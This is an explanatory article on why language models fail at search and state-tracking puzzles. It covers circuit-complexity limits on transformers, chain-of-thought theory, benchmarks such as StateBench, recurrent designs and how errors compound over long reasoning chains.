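# Why language models fail at search and state-tracking puzzles, and what prompting, longer reasoning and tools change

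## What search and state-tracking puzzles ask of a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers test them on puzzles with exact answers, such as colouring a network so that no two neighbours match, filling in a Sudoku grid, following objects as they change places, or reconstructing a program from examples of what it does. Models have often scored close to zero on these puzzles, sometimes in the same months that they completed long, multi-step practical tasks with files, databases and web pages.

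The puzzles require search and state tracking. Search means trying partial solutions in some order and undoing those that break a rule, until a full solution is found or shown not to exist. State tracking means working out the exact situation after a sequence of changes. How hard each is for a language model depends on how the model produces its answer.

A model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. It produces each token in a forward pass, which sends the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. The number of layers is the same for hard and easy questions, so a model that needs more computation than one pass provides has to get it by writing more tokens. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Many current models also have a setting, called reasoning effort, that controls how much they reason before they answer.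 More effort generally improves results and costs more, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators.

On its own, a model only produces text. A tool call is text that requests an outside action, such as running code or opening a file, and the harness is the software around the model that carries out the request. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* describes a loop in which the model proposes a call, the harness runs it, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. The harness also passes in the task and controls what the model keeps between steps.

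### Searching: a path in two colours

A very small graph-colouring puzzle has four points linked in a row, A-B-C-D. The task is to give each point one of two colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Suppose someone colours the points in the order A, D, B, C.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | | | | free choice |
| 2 | red | | | red | free choice, since D has no coloured neighbour |
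| 3 | red | blue | | red | A is red |
| 4 | red | blue | blocked | red | C touches a blue point and a red one |
| 5 | red | | | blue | clear B, return to D, try its other colour |
| 6 | red | blue | | blue | A is red |
| 7 | red | blue | red | blue | finished |

At step 4 the person can't tell from the colours on the page which earlier choice was the mistake. B is the most recent, but it had no alternative, because its other colour is red and A is red. D did have an alternative, so the person has to go back past B to D. To do that, they need a record of the order of their choices and the colours already tried at each point. Without it, they might clear D, colour it red again, and repeat the same steps. They also have to clear B, even though it ends up blue again, because in general anything decided after D may have depended on D.

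The order A, B, C, D would have avoided the dead end. With two colours, such an order always exists, because if you start at any point and work outwards along the links, each point leaves its neighbours only one colour. With three colours this no longer works, since a point leaves its neighbour two options and nobody knows a rule for choosing between them that works on every network. The number of possible colourings also grows fast, from 16 for four points and two colours, of which two are valid here, to about 3.5 billion for twenty points and three colours.

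A successful search produces a witness, a solution that anyone can check against the list of links. But to show that no colouring exists, a search has to rule out every branch, and a model that answers only "impossible" gives no evidence that it has done this.

### Tracking: a ball under three cups

*MET-Bench* (2025), a set of tracking tests in text and pictures, includes the shell game, in which a ball is hidden under one of three cups and the cups are swapped in pairs. Suppose the ball starts at position 1 and the swaps are 1 with 2, then 2 with 3, then 1 with 2, then 1 with 3. The ball moves to position 2, then to 3, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 1.

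This puzzle requires no search, because every swap has exactly one result and the player never has to choose or go back. But if the player misses the second swap and leaves the ball at 2, following the last two swaps perfectly takes it to 1 and then 3, when the true positions are 3 and then 1. A swap sends different positions to different positions, so a wrong belief before a swap is still wrong after it, and only a second mistake can correct it, by luck.

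Some changes erase earlier mistakes. If someone lifts the cups and shows the ball, the earlier moves no longer matter. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), which trains small models on shuffles of this kind written as code, avoids full reveals for that reason. Similarly, a line of code that sets x to 4 erases any earlier mistake about x, while a line that swaps x and y moves the mistake to y.

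Tracking state is also a different skill from looking something up. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested the two separately, using three to five named objects that change places through a series of swaps. The model then had to answer immediately, with separate questions about where a recently moved object was and what the last swap had been. Google's Gemma 4 26B could still read the events, and its failures came from updating the state. A model can therefore have the whole history in its context and still get the objects' positions wrong.

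*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that many other tracking tasks can be reduced mathematically to following the rearrangements of five or more objects, as in the cup game. These tasks include working out whether a long true-or-false formula holds, so the cup game is worth studying even though it may look simple.

### Where the two demands meet

Few puzzles involve only search or only state tracking. Sudoku is a search problem, but the solver also has to track which digits are still possible in each cell, and these change with every entry or erasure. In a sliding-block puzzle, the player has to track where the blocks are after each move and also search for a good sequence of moves.

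Working in text makes it harder to combine search with state tracking, because a model writing a chain of thought can only add to it and can't erase a wrong entry as a person with a pencil can. If the model abandons "D is red" and later writes "D is blue", both lines remain in the text, some distance apart, and the model has to work out which still holds. Undoing a step, one of the easiest parts of a search on paper, therefore becomes a small state-tracking problem, and a long search contains many of them.

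Program synthesis is also a search problem, in which the candidates are programs. The goal is to produce a program that meets a specification, which may be a set of examples, observed behaviour or a description. Suppose the program has to turn 2 into 5 and 3 into 7. "Add 3" gets only the first example right, while "double it and add 1" gets both right. The formula x² − 3x + 7 also gets both right, so a program can fit the examples and still be the wrong program. With ten possible instructions, there are a million programs six instructions long. Checking a candidate without running it requires state tracking, because someone has to step through it line by line and follow the value of each variable.

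### Quick to check, hard to find

Many of these puzzles are NP-complete. Informally, this means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows like some fixed power of the puzzle's size, such as its square or cube. Graph colouring with three or more colours is NP-complete, and Waugh (2026) notes in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* that many pencil puzzles are too.

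Older accounts often say that such problems probably need exponential time, which means that the work multiplies with each piece added to the puzzle. The usual form of that conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerned 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about true-or-false variables, and it is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than the hypothesis allows, though the method is still not quick in the sense above. OpenAI had announced an algorithm of the same kind on 26 October 2026. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that a problem must have at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses before OpenAI's algorithm does anything better than exhaustive search. No computer could store a problem nearly that large, so nothing has changed in practice for actual puzzles.

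NP-completeness does not explain every failure, however, because it describes what happens as puzzles grow without limit. An ordinary solver, a program that searches exhaustively for an assignment meeting formal constraints or shows that none exists, finishes a single nine-by-nine Sudoku in a fraction of a second. If a language model fails on the same grid, there must be another reason.

### What to ask about a score near zero

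Part of the reason may be that puzzle tests usually score all or nothing, so one wrong cell counts as a failure. This is fair, since a Sudoku with a wrong digit is not a solution, but it makes moderate accuracy look like incompetence. A model that filled each of 51 empty cells correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve about one grid in two hundred. Real errors are not independent, because one wrong digit tends to cause others, but the arithmetic shows that a score of 0.5% is a poor measure of the quality of the individual steps.

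Readers should check the model and date, the instance size, the reasoning setting, the tool access and the scoring rule before drawing any conclusion from a near-zero score.

The model's exact version matters because a result can go out of date within months. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record both the version and the provider, since two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide from ISED, also asks for the version and any setting that could change the result.

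Instance size is the number of points to colour, cells to fill or swaps to follow. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) increased the difficulty of an existing task, in which people swap the items they are holding, only by adding more swaps. An average over all sizes can hide that a model is reliable on small instances but almost always fails on large ones.

A low score can be due almost entirely to the reasoning setting. In March 2026, Waugh reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without tools, solved 0.33% of 300 pencil puzzles with reasoning off and 27.0% at the highest effort. The puzzles typically had about 100 cells. NAAIMES asks evaluators to publish the effort setting next to the score.

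Tool access changes what the test measures. A model that can run code may write a short program or call a solver instead of working through the search in text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the general point that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

The reader needs to know whether the scoring rule gives credit for partial answers and how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a puzzle on 75% of attempts will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, but on all three only about 42% of the time. The task itself may also be faulty. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. In one set of programming tests, a task could require a script without specifying a file path, even though the grader expected a particular path.

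Published results do not always report all five conditions. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide in early 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". A recent example of incomplete reporting is *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). It tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all released in September 2026, on long lists of changes to variables. All four did well when each change gave a variable a new value. When variables swapped contents or added to their own values, accuracy fell to chance on inputs of somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper reports the models, the sizes and the form of the answer, which was the full final state rather than a choice among five options. It does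 not report the models' reasoning effort or tool access. A model with a code interpreter could in principle run the list of changes as a program, so without knowing the tool access it is hard to tell how far the result reflects tracking in text.

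## What a model can work out before it writes anything

A model that has to answer at once must work out its answer in the forward pass that produces the first token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, an attention step lets each position in the text collect information from the positions before it, and a small network then transforms what that position has collected. All positions do this at the same time, using only results from the layer below. A longer prompt therefore increases the work in each layer without adding layers.

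This matters for state tracking because the obvious method handles one change at a time. Someone watching the cup game works out where the ball is after the first swap, then uses that to work out where it is after the second, so forty swaps take forty consecutive steps. If each layer handles one swap, a transformer with thirty layers can follow only the first thirty. To answer correctly, it needs a method with fewer consecutive steps, which exists for some puzzles but probably not for others.

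### The circuits that a single pass can match

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. They compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each take in some bits and output one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. They showed that, under an assumption about numerical precision, circuits in a class called TC$^0$ can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass.

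Each gate in a TC$^0$ circuit counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for "at most three" outputs 0 on 110011, which has four 1s. The number of gates can grow like a fixed power of the input's length, but the depth must stay fixed. Even so, these circuits can add and multiply long numbers.

NC$^1$ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take only two inputs each but whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels. Within that depth, two-input gates can together do the counting that one large gate does in a TC$^0$ circuit. NC$^1$ therefore contains everything in TC$^0$, though nobody knows whether it contains anything more.

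The precision assumption is that each number inside the transformer has on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. Twenty bits, for example, are enough to identify any position in a text of a million tokens. Without a limit on precision, a single number could store the whole input, and earlier theorists had shown that transformers with infinite precision could in principle run any computer program. Real models use 32 bits per number or fewer, so the assumption is fairly generous. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) reached the same limit on what transformers can compute, even with precision far beyond anything practical.

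Transformers can be trained quickly on huge amounts of text because they can process all positions in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal connect the limit to this parallelism, and speculate that any design equally easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

The theorem also applies to search. Unless NP-complete problems fall within TC$^0$, no transformer of this kind can decide in one pass, for inputs of every size, whether a true-or-false formula has a solution or whether a network can be coloured with three colours. The 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT don't change this, because every problem in TC$^0$ can be solved quickly and those algorithms still aren't quick.

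### Why tracking five objects is probably out of reach

Tracking is more surprising, because it requires no search and a person can do it with a pencil in one pass down the list. In 1986 David Barrington proved that every problem in NC$^1$ can be rewritten as a list of shuffles of five objects, so anyone who can track the shuffles can solve the problem.

Roughly, the construction takes two true-or-false inputs, x and y, and two shuffles, A and B. It has four steps: do A, do B, undo A, undo B. The steps that do and undo A happen only if x is true, and those for B only if y is true. If either input is false, any steps that remain are one shuffle followed by its undoing, so the objects end up in their original order. If both are true, the objects end up out of place, as long as doing A before B gives a different order from doing B before A. The final order therefore shows whether x and y are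 both true.

With five objects, you can choose A and B so that the leftover shuffle is of the same kind as A and B. You can then use it as A in a larger formula, and use that formula's leftover the same way in an even larger one. Each level of "and" makes the list about four times longer, which stays manageable because the formulas for NC$^1$ have only logarithmic depth. With four objects or fewer, the leftovers get simpler at each level until nothing is left, so the construction fails.

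So if a constant-depth circuit could track five objects through lists of any length, TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ would be the same class. Most theorists expect that they differ. If they do, no transformer within the precision assumption can track five objects through lists of every length in a single pass. The three-cup game is easier, since *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* notes that tracking three objects is in TC$^0$.

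### How much the theorem rules out

The argument depends on an unproved assumption, and results about constant-depth circuits are hard to prove. The strongest known results show only that some problems need slightly more wires than the input has bits. A somewhat stronger bound of the same form, for a problem such as five-object tracking, would prove that the two classes differ.

Assumptions of this sort also look less safe than they did a year ago. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an old conjecture about hardness. It rose to 96% after Anthropic and OpenAI proved another old conjecture within about a month of that refutation, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They proved that VP and VNP differ, which concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas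 need. Neither result settles whether TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ.

Even if they do, the theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is small. We can estimate how small, because two shuffles can be combined into one without knowing the order of the objects beforehand. A layer could combine the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. The next layer could combine the pairs into fours. Ten rounds cover 1,024 shuffles, and sixteen cover 65,536.

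Large models have dozens of layers. If a round takes one layer, or even a few, that is enough for lists far longer than those on which models usually fail. The theorem means that any given transformer can use this method only up to some list length. It doesn't explain a failure on twenty swaps, or on any single puzzle that someone might give a model.

### Shortcuts that models learn

The pairing method is a shortcut in that it gets the right answer without passing through each intermediate position in turn. Liu and colleagues described a version of it in 2023, in theoretical work on how transformers can imitate step-by-step machines. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* looked for the method in language models that the researchers had trained or fine-tuned to predict the order of objects after a series of shuffles.

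They trained a small classifier to read the current order of the objects from the model's internal activity at each layer. The number of positions where the classifier succeeded would grow by a fixed amount with each layer if the model worked through the list from left to right, and would double with each layer if the model combined shuffles in pairs. They also changed the first shuffle in the list, ran the model again, and pasted in activity from the original run, layer by layer, to see which parts restored the original answer.

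The models used one of two methods, neither of which simulated the shuffles from left to right. Some combined neighbouring shuffles in growing groups, as in the pairing method. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which takes only a few layers because it only requires counting. This rules out half of the possible orders, or 60 of 120 for five objects. These models then worked out the rest by also combining groups.

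The odd-or-even method is less reliable, since models seem to have trouble learning its second stage robustly. The choice of method sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. Models learned one method or the other largely by chance, although an extra training task could push them toward either. Two models that use different methods can therefore score the same on short lists but differently on longer ones, so a high score at one length is weak evidence of how well a model will do at another.

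### StateBench: four kinds of change

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts state-tracking problems by the kind of change they contain. Its benchmark, StateBench, has four tiers that differ in the shortcuts they allow.

| Tier | Example | A way to answer without following every step |
|---|---|---|
| Write once ("r-trivial") | set x to 4 and never change it | find x's first value |
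| Overwrite ("aperiodic") | set x to 4, later set x to 2 | find x's latest value |
| Self-update ("soluble") | add 5 to x, starting again from 0 past a maximum | add up the changes since x last received a fixed value, and take the remainder |
| Swap ("general finite") | exchange x and y | combine changes in growing groups |

The researchers first generate a list that mixes swaps with ordinary overwrites, then make the other three versions from it. For the self-update version, they replace each copying step with an addition that has the same result. For the overwrite version, they write in the value directly, and for the write-once version, they repeat the variable's initial value. All four lists have the same number of variables (2, 4, 8 or 16) and changes in the same places, so a difference in score between versions comes from the type of change. The lists run from 8 to 64,000 assignments.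 Each comes with one correct final state and four wrong ones, so a model guessing among the five has a 20% chance of being right.

In theory, the boundary between the tiers lies between self-update and swap lists. The paper proves that an idealised transformer with the precision Merrill and Sabharwal assume can handle write-once, overwrite and self-update lists of any length. If TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ, it can't handle every swap list.

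Transformers trained from scratch fell well short of this. These small models had 275 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were trained on lists of 8 to 256 assignments. They learned write-once and overwrite lists well at those lengths. Transformers with no explicit marking of word order failed as soon as the lists were longer than those used in training. Those with a standard method of marking positions kept working up to about ten times the training length, then declined too. None of the transformers fully learned the swap lists, even at the training lengths.

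The failure on swaps is roughly what we'd expect from the theory, though the theory doesn't rule out success at 256 assignments. The failure on long write-once lists has nothing to do with TC$^0$, since the model only has to find the first value each variable received. A method that works at every length exists, but the models didn't learn it from training on short lists.

Models trained on ordinary text, without practice on the task, did worse. Olmo 3 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter transformer, did well on write-once lists and got about 90% of overwrite lists right, though its accuracy fell as the lists grew. On swap lists it scored at chance at every length. The commercial models from the previous section did far better, but their accuracy collapsed on long self-update and swap lists.

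The theorem can't explain that collapse, because self-update lists are within TC$^0$. The scores also may not reflect what one forward pass can do, since the models' reasoning settings are unknown.

The share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result may better explain the gap between tiers. For a typical write-once or overwrite list, that share was 8%, because later values erase earlier ones or the changes have no effect. For self-update and swap lists, it was about 75%. Among the swap lists, those with a higher share were harder for the models trained on the task.

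When the researchers applied the same measure to ordinary Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, most shares were either very high or very low. Tracking artificial swaps therefore resembles part of what a model has to do when it works out the result of real code without running it.

### The same puzzle in other words

StateBench presents each list in six forms, including computer code, people moving between rooms, cubes that someone repaints, and instructions for filling in a spreadsheet. Another form imitates RULER, an older test of long-text reading, by hiding sentences about "magic numbers" in unrelated prose. The changes are the same in every form, but some small models scored near the maximum on write-once lists in the RULER style and near chance on the spreadsheet version. The 7B models also lost less accuracy on long lists in the RULER style.

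Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes its own blog, repeated the comparison with three small public models on 76 write-once problems with 11 to 145 assignments. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible answers, so the models could not write any reasoning.

| Model | RULER style | Computer code | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 85% | 76% | 25% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 97% | 93% | 42% |
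| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The smallest model solved 47 problems when they were worded in the RULER style but failed the same problems when they were worded as spreadsheet edits. The reverse happened with only one problem. Foma concludes that the spreadsheet wording fits badly with the text the models learned from. Length isn't the cause, because the RULER prompts were about twice as long as the spreadsheet ones. These problems require no tracking, so a tester who had used only the spreadsheet version would have mistaken trouble with the wording for an inability to track.

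The effect shrinks as models get larger, at least in this small sample. It still matters when reading the StateBench results for models trained on ordinary text, because the main figures give each model's best score over the six forms. Scores on any single form would be the same or lower. On the swap lists, even the best score was no better than guessing, so unlucky wording is unlikely to explain that failure.

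### Designs that carry a state forward

If models fail because they can do too few steps in sequence, a model whose number of sequential steps grows with the input should do better. A longer prompt doesn't add sequential steps, though it can still help. When testers made Claude Opus 4.5 answer maths problems immediately, it did substantially better with meaningless filler before the answer, although models from before 2024 had gained nothing from filler. The filler gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same.

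Recurrent models do lengthen the chain. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design in the StateBench paper, stores a table of numbers and updates it at every token, so each update starts from the result of the last. Leaving out some details, the update multiplies the table by

$$I - \beta kk^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix (which changes nothing), k is a direction that the network picks for the current token, and β sets the strength of the update. Suppose the table holds two values and k is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the multiplication swaps the two values exactly. With β = 1, it replaces both with their average, and the information about which was which is gone. One version of the design allows β to go up to 2 and the other stops at 1. The paper cites a proof that the version with the larger range can track any system with a finite number of states.

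The researchers trained both versions at the same size as the small transformers and on the same lengths. Both handled write-once, overwrite and self-update lists perfectly up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the longest training list. On swap lists, both were perfect at the training lengths, while the transformers never were. Past those lengths, the accuracy of the version limited to β = 1 fell immediately, while the version that allows β = 2 held up to about ten times the training length. Since size and task were the same, this is good evidence that the design itself makes a difference.

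Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with the version that can represent swaps at any length was also at chance on swap lists of every length. Like Olmo 3, it was trained on ordinary text. A model whose design allows tracking still needs training that requires it to track.

The limited version's success on self-update lists was surprising because an earlier proof seemed to show that it couldn't even tell an odd number of steps from an even one. That proof assumed exact arithmetic. The StateBench paper shows that a network that rounds to two decimal places can alternate forever between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16), and the current pair indicates whether the count is odd or even. Theorems about what a design can compute may therefore depend on details as small as rounding.

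*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) adds recurrence to an existing transformer instead. The model reads the input in chunks. After each chunk, a small extra module produces a short thought. Another module compresses the thought into a fixed-size block of numbers, which the model adds to its processing of the next chunk. The thoughts never become part of the text the model reads.

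The researchers tested it on two tasks, using Qwen2.5-Base with 0.5 billion parameters. In one, people flip a coin in turn and the model has to say which side is up. In the other, the model has to follow several number variables that affect one another. Every model reached 100% at the lengths it trained on and was then tested on sequences of up to 100 operations. After training on at most 10 coin flips, the model that answered directly got 55% right on the longer sequences, barely better than guessing, while the model with carried thoughts got 98%. On the variables task, after training on up to 40 operations, the model that answered directly got 2% and the model with carried thoughts got 98%.

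Keeping track of a coin takes only counting, so it is within TC$^0$. The model that answered directly could have learned a method that works on longer sequences but didn't, much like the small transformers on StateBench's write-once lists. A growing chain of steps wasn't enough on its own either. A model that wrote its reasoning as text got only 12% of the coin problems right after training on at most 10 flips, and 64% after training on up to 40. The model with carried thoughts also had help from its training data, which marked where in the input each intermediate result became available.

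The models ranked differently on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The model that wrote out its reasoning got 60.5% right, the one with carried thoughts got 42.2%, and the one that answered directly got 34.1%.

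## How written steps extend a model's reach and where errors build up

A model can carry what it has worked out by the last layer of a forward pass back to the first layer only by writing a token, which the next pass reads. In the cup game, if the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each pass needs only the last written position and the next swap on the list, so forty swaps take forty easy passes.

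*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes written steps as increasing the model's effective depth in proportion to the number of tokens it writes. The content of those tokens also matters. When a model tracks a ball through a list of swaps, writing "the ball is at 3" saves the result of a step, while writing "now swap 2 and 3" only repeats the list and leaves the ball's position for a later pass to work out.

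### What a given number of written steps can buy

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) extended their analysis of single passes to models that write before they answer. They found that the extra power depends on how many tokens the model writes relative to the input length, n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a suitable transformer can do |
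|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC$^0$ |
| About log n (20 for an input of a million tokens) | Slightly more at best, and they knew of no concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | Follow any system with a fixed number of states, including five shuffled objects |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n |

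To prove the third row, they built a suitable model by hand. At each step it needs the current state, which is the token it wrote last, and the next change on the list. To find the next change, it has to know how many steps it has already done, and an attention head can't count directly because it takes averages. But if a head spreads its attention evenly over k tokens, one of which carries a 1 and the rest a 0, the average is 1/k. The model can therefore represent its place in the list as a fraction. To compare fractions from different places, Merrill and Sabharwal use the function

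$$\phi(x,y)=\frac{(x,\;y,\;-x,\;-y)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2y^2}}$$

which depends only on the direction of (x, y) and not on its size. It gives the same result for (3/10, 1/10) as for (3/50, 1/50), so two counts match exactly when their results do. A second head uses the match to fetch the right change, and a small network looks up the new state. A list of n changes takes n + 1 written tokens.

The proof for problems in P uses the same function to imitate a computer with memory. Each token the model writes records a change to one memory cell. To read a cell, the model finds the latest token that changed it. In principle, a model can therefore undo a step even though it can't erase what it has written, as long as it always finds the latest entry for each cell.

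A chain of thought can carry out a backtracking search in this way, but it needs about as many tokens as the search has steps. For NP-complete puzzles, that number may grow faster than any polynomial in the puzzle's size. If P and NP differ, no transformer can solve all such puzzles with chains of polynomial length. With no limit on chain length, transformers can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to the overview in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

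Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a related result for models that store each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the input. Without written steps, these models can compute even less than TC$^0$ circuits, because they can do no more than circuits whose gates test whether all or any of their inputs are 1 but can't count the 1s. With T written steps, they can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, roughly by writing down the value of one gate at a time.

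### From possible models to trained ones

These theorems show that a suitable transformer exists. The researchers choose its weights themselves, and Merrill and Sabharwal also idealise the attention step and slightly change how the model rescales its numbers. They point out that the positive results don't directly imply that models can learn to use written steps effectively. The limits do apply to trained models, since training can't produce a model that computes what no transformer can.

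Feng and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn to use written steps on four tasks, including evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They had already proved that, if TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve either of these two tasks directly for inputs of every length. With written steps, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. For each task, they trained small transformers on a million examples, giving some models worked steps and others only the answers. Three-layer models trained on worked steps were almost perfect on all four tasks, even though a solution for five equations took roughly 500 tokens. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with more layers.

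The three-layer model also did well on expressions with 16 to 18 operations after training on expressions with up to 15. The extension is small, and the coin-flip results in the previous section showed that this kind of success isn't guaranteed.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

A trained model also makes occasional slips, which the theorems leave out. Suppose a chain has L steps, and that whenever everything so far is right, the next step is right with probability p. The first step is right with probability p, the first two with p × p, and the whole chain with

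$$P(\text{no slips}) = p^L$$

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten discs takes 1,023 moves. If the probability p of getting each move right is 0.999, a model has about a 36% chance of completing them all without an error, and it makes about one error on average. For an even chance of no errors, p has to be about 0.9993.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length at which the chance of success falls to s:

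$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For s = 0.5, this gives about 69 steps when p is 0.99, 693 when it is 0.999, and 6,931 when it is 0.9999. A model that is 99.9% accurate per step can therefore work through about ten times as many steps as one that is 99% accurate, although the difference looks negligible on a short test. Accuracy can also drop suddenly on longer puzzles even if the model is equally good at every step.

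The formula assumes that p is the same at every step. Errors don't have to be fully independent, because what happens after the first one doesn't affect whether a chain is flawless. But clustering matters if you estimate p from an average error rate. If a model's errors come in bursts, more of its chains will be error-free than that estimate implies.

It also assumes that the model never repairs a slip. Suppose it notices and fixes a share r of its slips immediately, but also spoils a share f of its correct steps while checking them. The error rate per step becomes

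$$(1-p)(1-r) + pf$$

With a per-step accuracy of p = 0.999, a model has a 36% chance of getting through 1,023 steps without an error. If it also checks its steps, fixing nine errors in ten and never spoiling a correct step, its chance rises to about 90%. But if it spoils even one correct step in a thousand, its chance falls to about 32%, slightly worse than with no checking. On a long chain, spoiling correct steps can matter as much as missing errors, because there are so many more correct steps than errors.

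Even if a model doesn't correct a mistake in its written steps, it can still reach the right answer if a later step happens to overwrite the mistake.

### What happens to accuracy during a long run

To test whether p stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, it receives one or more of these words and must look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

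They first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On each turn, they gave the model one word and asked for the new total immediately. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the chance of a run without errors fell below 50% within 15 turns for the best of them, Qwen3-32B. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

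Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so p was not constant. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, while smaller ones had declined. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell for all the models, including the largest, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that models learn in training to continue the patterns in a text, so earlier errors make further errors more likely.

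Self-conditioning affects a chain of steps only after the first error. It makes recovery less likely, because the model becomes less reliable just when it has to detect that error.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their training had rewarded successful answers, or because their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the text. Deleting the history also helped models without reasoning. Asking a model to check its answers helped only partly.

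The researchers then put all the words into a single turn and looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, got beyond six words. With reasoning, the results in 2025 varied widely between models.

| Model, with reasoning | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
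|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

The last column applies the p$^L$ formula to the measured lengths, so it doesn't count slips that the model repaired. Addition is also a forgiving task because a model can add separate groups of numbers and combine the totals, which it can't do when each step depends on the exact result of the last.

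### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues for a much lower limit. It claims that models lose track of exact states after 19 to 31 steps and that training can't do much about it. The main task starts with 8, 12 or 16 numbers in order. The model has to reach a given target order by swapping neighbours, writing out the full order after each swap. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, from 1 to 60. The grader performs the model's swaps and accepts any route that ends at the target.

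Each of the twelve models attempted 5,000 puzzles three times. Besides the basic version, the researchers tried telling the model the smallest number of swaps, giving it a solver that returns the answer, and encouraging it to reason at length. The table gives accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20. The last column gives the horizon, the paper's term for the depth at which unaided accuracy falls to 50%.

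| Model | Unaided | Told the number of swaps | With solver | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17% | 21% | 76% | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 22% | 78% | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 30% | 85% | 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 33% | 88% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 34% | 90% | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 36% | 88% | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 38% | 91% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 41% | 94% | 27 |
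| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 43% | 92% | 28 |
| o3 | 38% | 45% | 93% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 46% | 93% | 29 |
| o3-mini | 42% | 48% | 94% | 31 |

GPT-4o's unaided accuracy was 88% on puzzles up to depth 10, 43% at depths 21 to 30, and 7% beyond 50. With the solver, its accuracy fell from 94% to 82% over the same range, and the remaining errors came from formatting the request or copying the solution. Encouraging the models to take as many steps as they needed raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

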